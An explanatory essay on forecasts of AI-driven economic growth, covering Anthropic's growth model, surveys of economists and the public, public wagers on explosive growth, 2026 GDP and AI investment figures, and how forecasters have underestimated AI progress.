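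Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in people thinking that AI is economically important. It also based its measure of how much work AI currently affects partly on conversations with its own AI model, Claude. Because the equations and assumptions are published, sceptics can put in their own numbers, which is some protection against bias. The numbers matter more than the equations here, because the same equations produce growth of 2.4 or 15.4 percent depending on the inputs.

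Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 about what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it and how much time it will save. When they put the answers into the model, the median result was 5.3 percent growth in 2030. The public had predicted only 2.5 percent when Karger and colleagues asked about growth directly. The two surveys were more than five months apart, but timing probably doesn't explain the whole difference. People may not work out what their beliefs about AI imply for growth, or they may expect obstacles that the model leaves out.

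### Bets on fast growth

Some people in this debate have bet on the outcome. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sets out the terms, agreed in August 2026. William MacAskill and two others win if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real output per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by the same quarter a year earlier. A recovery from a recession therefore does not count. The figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, and AI systems do not count as people even if official statistics later include them in the population.

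MacAskill staked $10,000 against $40,000 from Ben Moll. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. All amounts rise with inflation. At these four-to-one odds, a bet on fast growth breaks even on average when fast growth has a 20 percent chance of happening.

Presumably MacAskill thinks the chance is higher than 20 percent and Moll thinks it is lower. People who expect explosive growth may also demand better odds than their beliefs alone would justify, because if they won, everyone would be much richer and the money would matter less.

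Growth in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario would be just high enough for MacAskill to win his bet in 2030. He could win without a growth jump, because a brief surge in adoption could be enough.

Hanson is on the other side of the bet, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). He can take that side and still think AI is the most likely cause of the next growth jump, because he has long expected human-level AI to arrive much later than most AI researchers expect.

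In August 2026, traders in Robinhood's prediction market *US real GDP growth in 2033* could pay 9 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the US economy grows by 6.1 percent or more that year, which suggests a chance of roughly 9 percent. But a contract for growth between 0.1 and 0.5 percent also cost 9 cents, and one for no growth or a shrinking economy cost 10 cents. Such similar prices for such different outcomes suggest that traders had little information about 2033, or that few people were trading.

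### Growth and AI spending in 2026

Current figures show no jump in growth. US output grew at an annual rate of 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026, revised up from 1.5 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk calls for GDP growth above 3.3% next year* (2026). The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1 percent in 2026. US output per hour of work has grown by an average of 1.6 percent a year since 2007 and would have to grow many times faster to support growth of 15 or 30 percent.

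The Federal Reserve's median projection for US growth in 2027 is 2.4 percent, according to The News International's *Elon Musk's 2027 AI forecast* (2026). Musk suggested in September that AI could raise growth to 4 percent, and later that month guessed it would be above 3.3 percent. He had also endorsed Douglas's advice about economic doublings in the 2030s. So even some people who expect extremely fast growth in the 2030s expect fairly ordinary growth in 2027.

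AI already has a large effect on growth through investment. Spending on AI equipment and buildings contributed 1.39 percentage points to US growth over the four quarters to September 2026, according to a Business Today report cited by EconoTimes. If the economy grew by about 2.2 percent over the same period, this spending would account for more than half of that growth. The net contribution could be smaller if the figure includes imported chips, because GDP counts only domestic production.

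This spending adds to GDP even if nobody uses the new data centres. If a company builds one for $10 billion with American labour and materials, GDP rises by $10 billion during construction. After that, the data centre adds to GDP only if people use its computers to produce something of value.

Investment also has to keep rising to keep adding to growth. The largest cloud computing companies plan to spend $500 billion more than they did in 2026, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). That increase is about 1.6 percent of US output. Spending it all on American goods and labour in one year would add about 1.6 percentage points to that year's growth. If spending then stayed at the new level, it would add nothing the next year, and if it fell back to its 2026 level, it would subtract about 1.6 points. The macroeconomists surveyed think a collapse in AI spending is the most likely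 cause of the next US recession, though their most common forecast is that the recession will start in 2029 or later.

The output people produce with AI is much harder to see in the statistics. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026, AI could help with about 14 percent of tasks and people used it on those tasks about a tenth of the time, so it affected 1.4 percent of all work. With their range of productivity gains, AI would have raised total productivity by only about 0.3 percent so far. Spread over two years, that is about 0.15 percentage points a year, much less than the 0.7-point revision to growth in the second quarter alone.

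They consider their estimate of tasks conservative, since it comes from late 2025 and leaves out tasks for which people rarely used Claude. But even if the true effect were three times as large, economists would have trouble separating it from ordinary fluctuations in growth. GDP also leaves out most of what people do with AI at home, such as planning a holiday or getting help with homework.

Evidence from jobs is mixed. An American study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others, cited by Karger and colleagues, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to other workers. A study of Danish workers found a similar fall, but it was no greater at firms that had adopted AI, so something other than AI may explain some of the decline. Even if AI caused all of it, replacing some junior workers would not by itself make the economy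 grow much faster.

More informative data may arrive soon. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, Korinek says that the next year or two will show how fast AI's abilities, use and effects on productivity are growing. In the model, nearly all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so the ordinary growth of 2026 fits all three, including the one that reaches 15 percent.

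### When forecasters underestimate AI

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. The general public and forecasters with highly accurate records on world events underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while the heads of AI companies were usually slightly too optimistic. Todd found that when a company head predicted something within six months, it was reasonable to expect it within six to eighteen months.

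Todd reports his own mistakes too. In 2025 he thought that continuing trends would take AI to 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but the best models reached 94 percent by September. Forecasters also underestimated sales. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was already $100 billion in July.

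The fastest predictions, however, did not come true on schedule. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that AI had progressed at about 65 percent of the pace in the scenario, which they had helped write. They later raised the estimate to about 75 percent.

Todd's results are a good reason to put the chance of rapid AI progress above the economists' 14 percent, especially since the economists answered before most of the progress of 2026. But a higher chance would raise their growth forecast surprisingly little. They forecast growth of 2.5 percent overall and 3.5 percent in the rapid scenario, which implies about 2.3 percent in the other scenarios. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 14 to 50 percent would raise expected growth only to about 2.9 percent, and even certainty would raise it only to 3.5 percent.

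These economists would also have to change their minds about how capable AI affects the economy before expecting much faster growth, and Todd's comparison provides little evidence about that effect. A better model can raise test scores as soon as developers release it, but it raises economic output only when people use it for something others will pay for. Even $100 billion of revenue is about a tenth of a percent of world output. Customers may gain far more than they pay, but revenue that small is consistent with either modest growth or the early stage of a boom.

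Forecasts of ordinary growth have done well during the same 18 months. This is evidence against forecasts of an immediate boom, such as GATE's default simulation, in which world growth reaches 23 percent in 2027. It is much weaker evidence about the 2030s, because no one would expect AI that affects between 1 and 2 percent of work to have raised growth much yet. Economists could be wrong about growth in a way that will show up only when people use AI far more widely.

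### From US growth to a world growth jump

The surveys, the Anthropic Institute model and most of the current data concern the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output. If the US economy grew by 15 percent while the rest of the world grew by 3 percent, world growth would be only 6 percent. Such fast growth would probably spread to other countries, but Moll could lose his bet years before world growth reached 10 percent.

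A few bets concern the whole world. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan bets Matthew Barnett, one of the researchers behind GATE, that gross world product will not rise more than 30 percent above its previous yearly peak in any year before 2043. The odds are four to one against such a rise. They set the stakes in shares rather than dollars because $2,000 might seem trivial after so much growth. Barnett would win after a single year of such growth, even if it stopped immediately afterward.

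In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan offers odds of five to one on broader terms. Karnofsky wins if world output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Quadrupling output in 20 years requires growth of about 7.2 percent a year, which is more than twice today's rate but far less than a growth jump would bring.

All these bets pay out regardless of what causes the growth. If cheap fusion or self-copying factories made world output grow by 31 percent in 2040, Barnett would win even if AI had contributed nothing. The surveys cover only one possible cause, AI. Karger and colleagues did not ask how fast the economy would grow with working molecular manufacturing or nearly free electricity, so their results cannot show whether economists would expect more growth from those than from AI. Economists may have ignored molecular manufacturing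 because its best laboratory result as of 2026 was a pattern of 18 carbon atoms.
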